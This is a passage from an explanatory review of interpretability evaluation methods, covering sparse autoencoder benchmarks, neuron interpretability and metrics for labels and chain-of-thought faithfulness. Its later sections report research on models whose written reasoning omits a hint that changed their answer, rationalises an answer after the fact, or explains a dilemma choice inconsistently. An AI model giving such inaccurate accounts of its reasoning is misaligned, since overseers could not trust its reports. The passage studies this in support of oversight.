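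The result also depends on the kind of circuit extracted. Sheng and Fu used three kinds: a compact core that preserves the prediction, a wider graph that adds the components that feed the core and carry its output, and the smallest graph they found whose error stays within a fixed budget. These contain different types of component, so an overlap found for one kind does not establish an overlap for another. Within each kind, three training conditions ranked in the same order by circuit size when Sheng and Fu repeated the extraction or represented attention differently. But for the third kind, that order changed when they raised the error budget from 0.04 to 0.08. They recommend reporting the extraction rule, the threshold, the tie-breaking rule and a random baseline with any claim about shared circuits.

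Low overlap also does not prove that two networks work differently. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so two networks could run the same procedure in differently numbered heads. In one proof task that Sheng and Fu traced in detail, the dense and sparse networks followed the same route, from reading the premises through attention to the final choice of proof step, but used different components.

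## Quality metrics for sparse autoencoders

A circuit made of neurons or attention heads is only as easy to understand as its parts, and for years most researchers thought that single neurons respond to jumbles of unrelated things. They train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to get better parts. An SAE takes the model's activity at one layer, a list of numbers $x$, and rewrites it in two steps:

$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D.$$

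The encoder first computes how strongly each dictionary item, or latent, is active, using ReLU to set negative values to zero. The decoder then multiplies each strength by its latent's fixed direction and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and offsets $b$ to minimise the loss given in the introduction, which is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the strengths $h$. Newer designs enforce sparsity in other ways. For instance, a TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ strongest latents and sets the rest to zero.

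### Reconstruction and sparsity

The usual measure of an SAE's sparsity is $L_0$, the average number of latents active at once. For reconstruction, explained variance is 1 minus the squared error of $\hat{x}$ as a share of the total variance of $x$. Loss recovered instead tests whether the model still works when the reconstruction replaces the original activity. Karvonen and colleagues define it as

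$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0},$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's ordinary error in predicting the next word, $H^*$ is the error with the reconstruction in place, and $H_0$ is the error with the activity set to zero.

Loss recovered has the same weakness as the faithfulness ratios for circuits, because it depends on the ablation used as the baseline. Suppose the model's loss is 2.0 normally, 2.4 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations, and 10 when zeros replace them. The SAE then recovers 95% of the loss. With a baseline that replaces the activations with their average, giving a loss of 6, the same SAE would recover 90%.

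More fundamentally, a worse dictionary can score better. Suppose one direction in the model's activity stands for "mammal" and another, at right angles to it, stands for "pig". Text about pigs activates both with strength 1. An SAE with one latent for each concept uses two latents on such text, with a total strength of 2. Another SAE could have a "pig" latent that points halfway between the two directions and a "mammal" latent that does not activate on pigs. It uses one latent, with a strength of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Both SAEs reconstruct the activity perfectly, so their explained variance and loss recovered are equal, but the second has a lower $L_0$ and training penalty, which count as better. Yet anyone who used its "mammal" latent to find text about mammals would miss the text about pigs.

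Researchers call this feature absorption. In real SAEs, a latent for words that start with S might fire on 95% of them and miss the other 5% for no evident reason.

### What SAEBench adds

SAEBench (Karvonen et al., 2025) is a suite of eight metrics meant to catch such problems. Three of them are loss recovered, automated interpretation and unlearning. In automated interpretation, a language model labels latents, and the score is how well the labels predict where the latents fire. Unlearning measures how well suppressing latents removes dangerous biological knowledge without harming other knowledge. The other five metrics start from concepts that people have labelled in advance.

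Sparse probing uses texts labelled by whether a concept applies, such as biographies labelled by whether the person is a nurse. It finds the $k$ latents whose average activity differs most between the two groups and trains a simple classifier on those latents alone. The score is the classifier's accuracy on new texts. If a single latent represents the concept, accuracy is high even with $k = 1$.

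Spurious correlation removal (SCR) needs texts with two labels, such as profession and gender. A classifier learns to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it picks up gender as well as profession. The test then sets the latents most closely tied to gender to zero and measures the classifier's accuracy on a balanced set of texts. The score is

$$\frac{a_1 - a_0}{a_{\max} - a_0}.$$

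Here $a_0$ and $a_1$ are the accuracies before and after the ablation, and the ceiling $a_{\max}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained to predict profession from unbiased examples. If the ablation raises accuracy from 65% to 80% and the ceiling is 95%, the score is 0.5.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses texts from several classes, such as five professions, with one classifier per class. For each class, it zeroes the latents that matter most to that class's classifier. The score is that classifier's drop in accuracy minus the average drop for the other classifiers. If zeroing the "dentist" latents lowers the dentist classifier's accuracy by 20 points and the others' by 4 points on average, the score for that class is 0.16.

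RAVEL tests whether editing latents can change one fact without changing related ones. It uses prompts about entities with several known attributes, such as a city's country and language. A trained mask selects latents, and the test copies their values from "Tokyo" into "Paris". The cause score measures how often the model then outputs Japan as the country of Paris, and the isolation score measures how often it still outputs French as the language. The disentanglement score averages the two.

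The absorption metric uses the first letters of words. A classifier trained on the model's activity gives a direction for "starts with S", and sparse probing identifies the SAE's main latents for S. For each word the classifier gets right, the metric measures how much of the activity along that direction comes from other latents. If the main latents contribute 3 of 4 units and other latents contribute the remaining 1, the absorption for that word is 0.25. SAEBench averages this over words and reports 1 minus the average, so higher is better.

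Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, mostly on Google's small language model Gemma-2-2B, and found that the added metrics changed the ranking. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries so that a small first part must reconstruct the activity on its own, reconstructed less accurately than several other designs at low $L_0$, but did best on sparse probing, SCR, TPP, RAVEL and absorption over the usual range of $L_0$. Gated SAEs likewise beat p-annealing SAEs on loss recovered but lost to them on absorption.

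The best dictionary size also depends on the metric. Going from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents generally improved loss recovered and automated interpretation in every design, but worsened absorption and SCR in most. This is probably because a larger dictionary splits one concept across many latents, so a test that examines or removes a few of them captures less of the concept. Matryoshka SAEs mostly did not show this decline.

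Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, found a similar conflict in image models. They matched latents to attributes that people had marked in pictures, such as a bird's striped belly. They then tested whether the matched latents switched on or off correctly between pairs of synthetic images that differed in exactly one attribute. Larger dictionaries gave better matches but tended to respond less reliably to the edits. Part of the better matching comes from having more latents to choose from, so Klotz and colleagues also report the matching score minus that of an untrained SAE of the same size.

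No value of $L_0$ was best for every metric either. TPP and RAVEL scores were highest above 400 active latents, well above the usual range of 20 to 200, while the latents of sparser SAEs were often easier to label. Some results also depended on the language model. The Matryoshka advantage on SCR did not appear in the much smaller Pythia-160M, perhaps because a small model represents concepts such as professions less clearly. Karvonen and colleagues decline to merge the eight metrics into one score because any weighting would be arbitrary.

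### The smallest difference that means anything

An author who reports a higher SAEBench score also has to show that it isn't luck. Fixing the random seed makes a score repeatable, but it doesn't show how much the score would change with another seed. To measure this, Chanin ran the evaluations five times with different seeds on the same published SAE, which has about 65,000 latents and was trained on Gemma-2-2B. All the variation in scores therefore came from the metrics.

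| Metric | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
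| RAVEL cause score | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

(The metric called sae-probes is a later version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five.)

The last column is for someone who scores two SAEs once each. Both scores carry noise, so the standard deviation of their difference is $\sqrt{2}$ times that of one score. Five runs also give only a rough estimate $s$ of the standard deviation, and the usual correction for this, from the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, is a multiplier of 2.78 for 95% confidence. The smallest reliable gap is therefore

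$$2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s.$$

For automated interpretation, $s$ is 0.004, so the gap is about 0.016. If one SAE scores 0.839 and a new design scores 0.850, the difference of 0.011 is within the noise and doesn't justify calling the new design more interpretable. Much of this noise comes from the test's random choice of 1,000 latents to label. When Chanin used the same 1,000 every time, the standard deviation on this SAE fell to 0.002. On three other SAEs, the reduction was smaller or invisible at the precision reported.

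Averaging five runs of each SAE lowers the multiplier from Chanin's formula from 3.93 to about 1.46, which lowers the threshold for automated interpretation to about 0.006. The paper gives a multiplier of roughly 1.0, which does not match its formula. The thresholds apply most directly to this one SAE, since the noise differed by up to a factor of two among the four SAEs tested.

For TPP with 50 latents removed, the smallest reliable gap is almost as large as the score itself. The RAVEL cause and isolation scores are both fairly noisy, with standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018, but the standard deviation of their average is only 0.001. It would be about 0.013 if the two scores varied independently, so they must move in opposite directions from run to run, presumably because mask training ends with a different tradeoff between changing the country and preserving the language. An author who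 reported only the cause score could easily mistake such a shift for progress.

### What happens during training

Chanin next trained four quite different SAEs, two Matryoshka and two BatchTopK (a TopK design that sets the number of active latents per batch), and scored them at 28 points during training. Most metrics rose, but TPP and SCR both fell in all four SAEs when set to remove 50 or more latents. SCR also fell in both BatchTopK SAEs at its standard setting of 10 latents. In one of them, it fell by 0.065 per billion training tokens, so a researcher who relied on it would have stopped training early. The total drop over the period measured was about 0.09, roughly three times the smallest reliable gap in the table.

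Chanin treats a score that falls during training as a sign that the metric is broken. This assumes that training makes an SAE better at whatever the metric measures. Absorption is a counterexample, because the training objective favours a dictionary that separates concepts less well. The decline alone would be weak evidence, but SCR and TPP also ranked the SAEs differently depending on how many latents they removed, and both did poorly in tests on artificial data with known features. Chanin advises against using either metric because of all these results, which together are persuasive.

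Karvonen and colleagues reported that Matryoshka SAEs led by 30–40% on SCR and absorption, margins that noise is unlikely to explain. However, Chanin advises against using SCR, and the audit left out absorption because that metric tests for one specific fault. The advantage on RAVEL and sparse probing is safer evidence for Matryoshka SAEs.

Even among these four SAEs, the metrics differed greatly in how reliably they distinguished one SAE from another. Chanin divided the spread in scores between the SAEs by the variation from one checkpoint to the next. The ratio was 14.2 for reconstruction error, 5.4 to 6.6 for sae-probes and 1.8 for automated interpretation. For the RAVEL cause and isolation scores it was about 1 or less, so choosing the best SAE from a single checkpoint would be close to random.

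### Comparing variants of one design

Authors usually compare SAEs that are much more alike. For a more realistic test, Chanin trained four variants of Matryoshka SAEs with three random seeds each. The variants differed only in how many nested dictionary sizes each training step used. This design separates the variance of a score into differences between variants, between seeds within a variant, and from checkpoint to checkpoint.

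| Metric | Variant | Training seed | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 25% | 26% | 49% |
| Automated interpretation | 16% | 11% | 72% |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | 10% | 13% | 77% |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 9% | 45% | 46% |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 5% | 71% | 24% |

Only the first column is useful to someone choosing a variant. In simulations with pure noise, the variant's share exceeded 20% less than once in a thousand trials, so Chanin used 20% as the threshold for a reliable difference. Seven of the 34 scores passed, but they amount to about four separate measurements. Three of them (squared error, explained variance and the angle between $x$ and $\hat{x}$) measure nearly the same thing. The others were the share of latents that ever fire, RAVEL disentanglement, and sae-probes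 with one and with five latents. The sae-probes score fell short at three other settings.

RAVEL barely belongs on the list, because the training seed affected its score as much as the variant did. Its rankings of the four variants had an average correlation of only 0.20 between seeds, compared with 0.67 for sae-probes with one latent and 1 for reconstruction error.

For nine of the 34 scores, including SCR and TPP at their standard setting and sparse probing with one latent, each of the three seeds produced a different winner. If a paper had trained each variant once and reported one of these scores, its winner would have depended on the seed. Chanin points out that nine is no worse than chance. If the winner were chosen at random from four variants, three seeds would give three different winners 38% of the time, so 34 independent random metrics would produce about 13 such cases.

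Stable metrics could still disagree. For every seed, the variant with one sampled dictionary size had lower reconstruction error, while the variant with two scored better on sae-probes with five latents. Running more seeds would therefore not settle which variant is better.

The rankings from different metrics had an average Spearman correlation of 0.44 on the four dissimilar SAEs and 0.08 on the four similar ones. On the similar SAEs, even sparse probing with one latent and with ten, two settings of the same test, had a correlation of −0.4. With only four SAEs in each ranking, any single correlation is imprecise. The average of 0.08 could mean that the metrics are too weak to identify the better variant, or that the variants hardly differ in anything except reconstruction. Either way, a slightly better score on one metric is poor evidence that a new design is better.

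Apart from reconstruction, sae-probes was the metric that held up best, probably for two reasons. It averages over 113 datasets, so no single dataset has much influence, and it sets the strength of the classifier's penalty by cross-validation instead of fixing it in advance. Ordinary sparse probing measures the same thing with five datasets, and its one-latent score was about nine times as noisy on the fixed SAE. This suggests some other metrics could improve considerably with more data.

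The sae-probes, sparse probing and automated interpretation metrics use only the encoder. When Chanin shuffled the decoder, so that every latent wrote some other latent's direction back into the model, these three scores changed by no more than their noise, while SCR, TPP and RAVEL scores fell sharply. So sae-probes, the most reliable metric, does not measure whether a latent has a sensible effect on the model. SCR, TPP and RAVEL do, but Chanin advises against two of them.

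### Do single neurons need a dictionary?

SAEs would be less necessary if the model's own neurons were understandable. Much like an SAE latent, a neuron in a language model takes on a single strength for each piece of text and adds a fixed direction, scaled by that strength, to the model's activity. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are understandable as they are. The essay drew wide attention, and the debate since has depended largely on what each side counts.

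Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, counts the jobs of each neuron pole, meaning one sign of a neuron's activity (positive or negative). A neuron that did one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative would count as two poles with one job each. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, and an Anthropic study of a small model gave the median neuron 0 out of 14 points. The models, tools and definitions have all changed since then, and the percentages alone do not show how much each change contributed.

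Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends heavily on definitions. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later also "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata counts this as one job with an offshoot, but a rater who saw only the texts might well count two. Another neuron fires on the Titanic and, more weakly, on other voyages and steam engines. Whether it has one job or several depends on how weak an activation the rater includes. Counting only strong activations in small samples, Cammarata puts the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures closer to 97%.

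The same question arises for the best-known example of a jumbled neuron, one in an image model that responded to both cats and cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both, which would mean it responds to a single feature. It would still be as inconvenient as before for finding pictures of cats.

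In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic assessed neurons by what they add to the model's output instead of what makes them fire. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, and the neuron's automatically written description doesn't mention the name "John", but the neuron adds "John" to the output in both contexts.

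Shone and Dunlap reach a similar conclusion to Cammarata's, but their 1% and Cammarata's 2–4% measure different things. One is a share of sampled cases and the other a share of neuron poles, and a neuron can pass one test and fail the other. Shone and Dunlap's count also relies on a second interpretability method, the Jacobian lens, to translate a neuron's direction into words. The lens averages gradients over many positions in a text, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that very noisy gradients at some positions corrupt the average. An error in the lens could make a neuron's output look simpler or more mixed than it is.

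In Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) use yet another unit, the computational role. They traced which other components drive each neuron in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and which ones use its output, then grouped the results into roles. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest. They treat similarity of meaning among the texts that activate a neuron as secondary, because what counts as "one concept" depends on where one draws the boundary. Written descriptions of the neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, but the comparison was with random text, which is easier to rule out than text on a closely related topic.

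Tigges and colleagues also measured sparsity. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%, so the model's predictions on any one piece of text depend mostly on a small share of its neurons. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. As models in the Gemma 3 family grew, the share of neurons they had to keep fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose about twentyfold because larger models have many more neurons. The larger models are therefore harder to interpret for a person who has to read the active neurons one by one, even though they are cleaner by share.

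testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that the choice of dataset also affects how interpretable neurons look. A neuron with a rare second function will seem to have only one in any sample where the second doesn't appear.

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that other critics find the claim too strong. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be right, because researchers can know what each neuron responds to without knowing how thousands of them combine to produce an answer.

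Measuring how useful neurons are for a specific task is one way to avoid the problem of counting. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used single neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

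## Scores for explanations written in words

A language model can label neurons and SAE latents. It can also explain its own answers, either afterwards or in a chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before answering. Both kinds of explanation are easy to overrate because they are easy to read. Labels are simpler to check, because researchers can record when a latent is active and compare the record with the label.

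### Predicting activity from a label

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced simulation scoring in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the OpenAI project behind the 1.7% figure in the previous section. Once GPT-4 has labelled a neuron, a language model that sees only the label predicts, word by word, how active the neuron will be on a set of texts. The score is the correlation between the predictions $c_i$ and the real activations $a_i$:

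$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(a_i-\mu_a)(c_i-\mu_c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the means and standard deviations.

Predicting a number for every word is slow. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced cheaper methods, including detection scoring. A language model receives the label and a mixture of texts, some of which activate the latent, and says which texts fit the label. The score is how often it is right. (Both scores are noisy, as earlier sections described.)

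The choice of texts and the formula matter a great deal. Suppose a latent responds to tennis, and ten texts produce these activations:

| Subject of the text | Activation | Fits "tennis" | Fits "sport" | Fits "Wimbledon" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Wimbledon final | 8 | yes | yes | yes |
| A tennis racket | 6 | yes | yes | no |
| A tennis lesson | 4 | yes | yes | no |
| Football, golf, swimming (three texts) | 0 | no | yes | no |
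| Cooking, tax, weather, poetry (four texts) | 0 | no | no | no |

Recall is the share of activating texts that fit the label. Precision is the share of texts fitting the label that activate the latent. F1 combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$. The correlation uses a predicted activation of 1 if a text fits the label and 0 if not.

| Label | Recall | Precision | F1 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
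| "Tennis" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| "Sport" | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| "Wimbledon" | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The broad label has perfect recall and the narrow one has perfect precision. F1 and correlation both rank the right label first, but they rank the two wrong labels in opposite order because correlation gives more weight to the strongest activation.

Detection scoring can easily miss that a label is too broad. Suppose a feature responds only to texts about tennis but is labelled "sport". If one text in 1,000 is about tennis and nine are about other sports, the label's precision is only 10%. But a test with 25 random texts has about an 80% chance ($0.991^{25}$) of including none about other sports, in which case the label gets a perfect score.

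*Semantic Regexes* (2025) accordingly treats detection-style metrics as similar to recall, since they favour slightly broad labels. Other metrics generate new texts from the label and measure whether the latent activates on them. These are closer to precision and favour slightly narrow labels. *SAEExplainer* (2026), a method for writing labels, includes a metric of this second kind that is meant to penalise vague labels. A language model writes some texts that should activate the latent strongly and some that should not, and the score is the difference in average activation. If the second group of texts is about cooking and tax, then of the labels above, "tennis" would score 6, "sport" 3 and "Wimbledon" 8. The metric penalises the vague label, but it also scores the narrow label above the correct one.

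### Which label metrics pass basic checks

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, put 18 label metrics into one form. Each metric takes two lists, one of how active the neuron is on each input and one of whether the label fits that input. They tested the metrics by altering the second list. The missing labels test removes half of the "fits" marks at random, as if the label were too narrow. The extra labels test adds marks at random until there are twice as many, as if the label were too broad. A metric passes if its score falls by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons, both on real networks and on idealised neurons.

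They also used neurons whose concepts they knew, such as those in a classifier's final layer, where each neuron stands for one class. The last column below shows how consistently each metric scores correct labels above incorrect ones. A perfect metric would get 1, and guessing would get about 0.

| Metric | Neurons whose score falls, missing labels | Neurons whose score falls, extra labels | Known concepts |
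|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | 0.72 |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| Correlation, inputs drawn evenly | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |
| Correlation, half from top activations | 88% | 60% | 0.66 |

Only five of the 18 metrics passed: F1, correlation, cosine similarity and two others built for rare events. Most of the others failed because they handle rare activations poorly. When a neuron hardly ever fires, for example, accuracy stays high even if the label is wrong, because nearly all inputs neither activate the neuron nor fit the label. Having people judge whether a label fits a neuron's top-activating inputs, perhaps the most common evaluation, measures only recall.

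The last two rows use the same formula on different inputs. Bills and colleagues drew half of their inputs from the neuron's strongest activations, and later work on SAEs copied this sampling scheme. It saves money but makes correlation behave more like recall. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why, in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), the labels had a precision of only 0.64 and a recall of 0.50 among the 0.6% of neurons with the best simulation scores.

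The two tests are easy to pass, since a fall of 0.001 is enough. Removing and adding marks at random is also artificial, though replacing a concept with a real broader category gave nearly the same results. More seriously, all 18 metrics concern only what makes a neuron fire. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* also intervened on the neurons and found no evidence that they carried the labelled concept through to the model's output. *Semantic Regexes* therefore adds a third kind of metric, which tests whether the label matches the text a model writes when researchers artificially activate the latent.

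### What tests of self-explanations measure

Researchers test a model's account of its own reasoning by changing something and seeing what happens to the answer, because there is no recorded activity to compare the account with. Each test implies a different definition of "faithful".

| Test | Procedure | Result that counts as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cut the reasoning short and ask for the answer | The answer changes |
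| Adding mistakes | Insert an error and let the model continue | The answer changes |
| Filler tokens | Replace the reasoning with dots | The answer changes |
| Paraphrasing | Reword the reasoning | The answer stays the same |
| Hint | Add a hint that changes the answer | The explanation mentions the hint |
| CC-SHAP | Compute which input words influence the answer and which influence the explanation | The same words matter for both |
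| Simulatability | Let an observer predict the model's answers with and without the explanation | The explanation improves the predictions |

Under the first four tests, which Lanham and colleagues proposed in 2023, an explanation is faithful if the answer depends on its content. These are deletion tests applied to sentences, so they have the same problem with substitutes. A model that could solve the problem anyway will give the same answer without the text, even if the text describes the solution correctly. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by Ye, Loffgren and colleagues, refines the approach by corrupting one step at a time and standardising the resulting drop in confidence.

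In the hint test, researchers add a remark such as "I think the answer is C" to a question. If the model switches to C without mentioning the remark, they count its explanation as unfaithful. They must also decide what counts as a mention. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases: a search for set phrases, the same search backed by a language model, and a separate language model as judge. Young concludes that the usual single figures, such as the finding that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledges hints 39% of the time, do not measure an objective property of a model. Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a missing mention does not by itself prove unfaithfulness. The test is also becoming less useful because hints rarely change the strongest models' answers.

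### Edited models as an answer key

Testing a faithfulness metric requires explanations whose faithfulness is already known. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, produce them by editing what a model treats as fact. They give one copy of a model the false fact that Rihanna is a researcher and another copy the false fact that she is a lawyer. Both copies should answer no when asked whether Rihanna is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is therefore faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second.

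Causal diagnosticity is the share of such pairs in which a metric scores the faithful explanation higher, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5. The benchmark has four tasks: fact-checking, completing analogies, counting objects and multi-step reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava ran it on two open models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

The benchmark's results depended heavily on its own scoring rules. The paper's first version, from February 2025, gave no credit for ties and concluded that all the metrics often failed to beat guessing. The version published in November named filler tokens the best metric overall. The table averages the published scores over three tasks and both models. It omits analogies, where Zaman and Srivastava consider the results unreliable because the edits often failed.

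| Metric | First version | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Early answering | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| CC-SHAP (for chains of thought) | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Simulatability | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 | 0.48 |

Paraphrasing fell from first to last, and filler tokens rose from second-last to first. The CC-SHAP scores for fact checking and object counting are identical in both versions, so the models and explanations there probably did not change. Simulatability almost always gives both explanations the same score, so the new rule for ties explains its jump. The rule cannot fully explain why filler tokens went from 0.28 to 0.89 on fact checking with Gemma, because half credit for ties could have raised that score to 0.64 at most. A likelier cause is that Zaman and Srivastava now count only a fall in the model's confidence as a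 sign of faithfulness, whereas an absolute difference would also count a rise. They say this choice has a significant effect.

The high score for filler tokens may also be weaker evidence that the metric measures faithfulness than it seems. The metric is the model's confidence when given the explanation minus its confidence when given dots instead. The dots are nearly the same for both explanations in a pair, so the metric mostly compares how confident the model is with each explanation. In the main experiments, the "edit" is just a sentence in the prompt, and the unfaithful explanation contradicts it. A metric could therefore do well by detecting contradictions with the prompt.

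Simulatability barely distinguishes the two explanations in a pair, because both support the same answer and so help an observer predict it. The benchmark cannot evaluate the hint test, because that test requires the model to write a new explanation. The benchmark also uses explanations that Zaman and Srivastava constructed to mention the edited fact, which a model's own explanations often leave out.

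### Human labels for reasoning

For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label over 1,000 chains of thought from four models as faithful or unfaithful. For each unfaithful chain, the experts also identified the reason and the steps responsible. They discussed disagreements and discarded the cases they could not resolve. Since nobody can see the model's actual reasoning, the experts relied on visible signs, such as skipped steps or arguments that consider only the evidence for one option.

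Eleven detection methods were then tested on how well they reproduced these labels. Averaged over the 16 combinations of model and dataset, a language model judging the whole chain had an F1 of 62%, and one judging step by step had 55%. Adding mistakes scored 45%, early answering 41%, paraphrasing 40% and removing steps 36%, compared with 32% for random guessing. Early answering scores lower than adding mistakes here but much higher in the published diagnosticity scores, so evaluations of metrics can also produce conflicting rankings.

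Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, examined one metric on this benchmark more closely. It removes each of the $T$ steps in turn and averages the change in the probability of the final answer $a$:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\big|P(a\mid\text{all steps})-P(a\mid\text{all steps except }i)\big|.$$

A higher score is supposed to mean a more faithful chain. But when Angdembay and colleagues compared a random faithful chain with a random unfaithful one, the faithful chain scored higher only 35% of the time, which is worse than chance. Chains that the experts considered faithful and that reached the right answer had the lowest average score of any group, 0.23. Those with right answers but after-the-fact justifications averaged 0.41. The researchers suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can fill in a missing step, while an argument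 built around an answer chosen in advance fails without it.

On the same scale, labeling every wrong answer unfaithful scored 70%, higher than every metric except a language model used as a judge, which scored 78%. The judge scored 83% on correct answers and 68% on wrong ones. No other metric clearly beat chance on wrong answers, which matters because 69% of the unfaithful chains in the released data end in wrong answers. The original paper's counts give a share of only 52% (204 of 389), so the exact figure is uncertain.

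These results favour language models as judges, but the design also favours them, because the experts and the judge look for much the same visible signs in the same text. A fluent account of reasoning that never took place could fool both. The experts' labels therefore measure something close to plausibility, and a deletion metric that disagrees with them may still be right about what the answer depends on.

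Angdembay and colleagues addressed this with a second test that needs no human labels. They collected chains in which a model solved a problem it had first got wrong, after a hint that the chain didn't mention, and compared them with chains from problems it solved unaided. The step-removal metric again pointed the wrong way, with scores of 39% for Llama-3.1-8B and 25% for Qwen-2.5-7B. This agreement with the first test is less independent than it looks. The model could already solve the unaided problems, so removing a step was always likely to matter less. A fresh attempt without the hint also solved 59% of the hinted problems, so in many cases the hint may not have caused the change.

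### The case that self-explanations help

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure what an explanation tells an observer instead of searching for failures. A model answers a question and explains its answer, for instance whether a patient with a given profile has heart disease. A second model, the predictor, then guesses what the first will answer for a slightly different patient, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. Normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

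$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}.$$

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the NSG is 0.06/0.20, or 30%.

The altered questions are real records from seven datasets on health, business and ethics that differ from the original in at most two features. This avoids impossible patients and lets explanations show how features combine. In tests with 18 models, 7,000 pairs of questions and five predictors, every model's explanations improved the predictions. The NSG ranged from 11% to 37%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. Perfect scores were impossible because models do not always answer the same question the same way. For Qwen3-32B, even a predictor that knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have reached an NSG of only 78%, compared with the 36% achieved with the model's explanations.

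The average includes some bad failures. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors guessed wrong after reading the explanation. For example, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it avoids active intervention when the numbers are equal. But it chose to swerve when the genders were swapped. NSG also varied by subject, from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes.

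### Prediction and causation come apart

Mayne and colleagues call the causal faithfulness of explanations "theoretically distinct" from what they measure, and one of their experiments shows how much the two can differ. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. This second model had no access to the first model's reasoning and so could not report it, yet its explanations improved predictions almost as much. For the GPT-5 family, the NSG was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements, and across the five families the replacements kept 88% to 95% of the gain. The remaining 1.7 to 4.3 points are evidence that models have some private information about themselves, but most of the predictive value comes from reasons that any capable model would give for the same answer.

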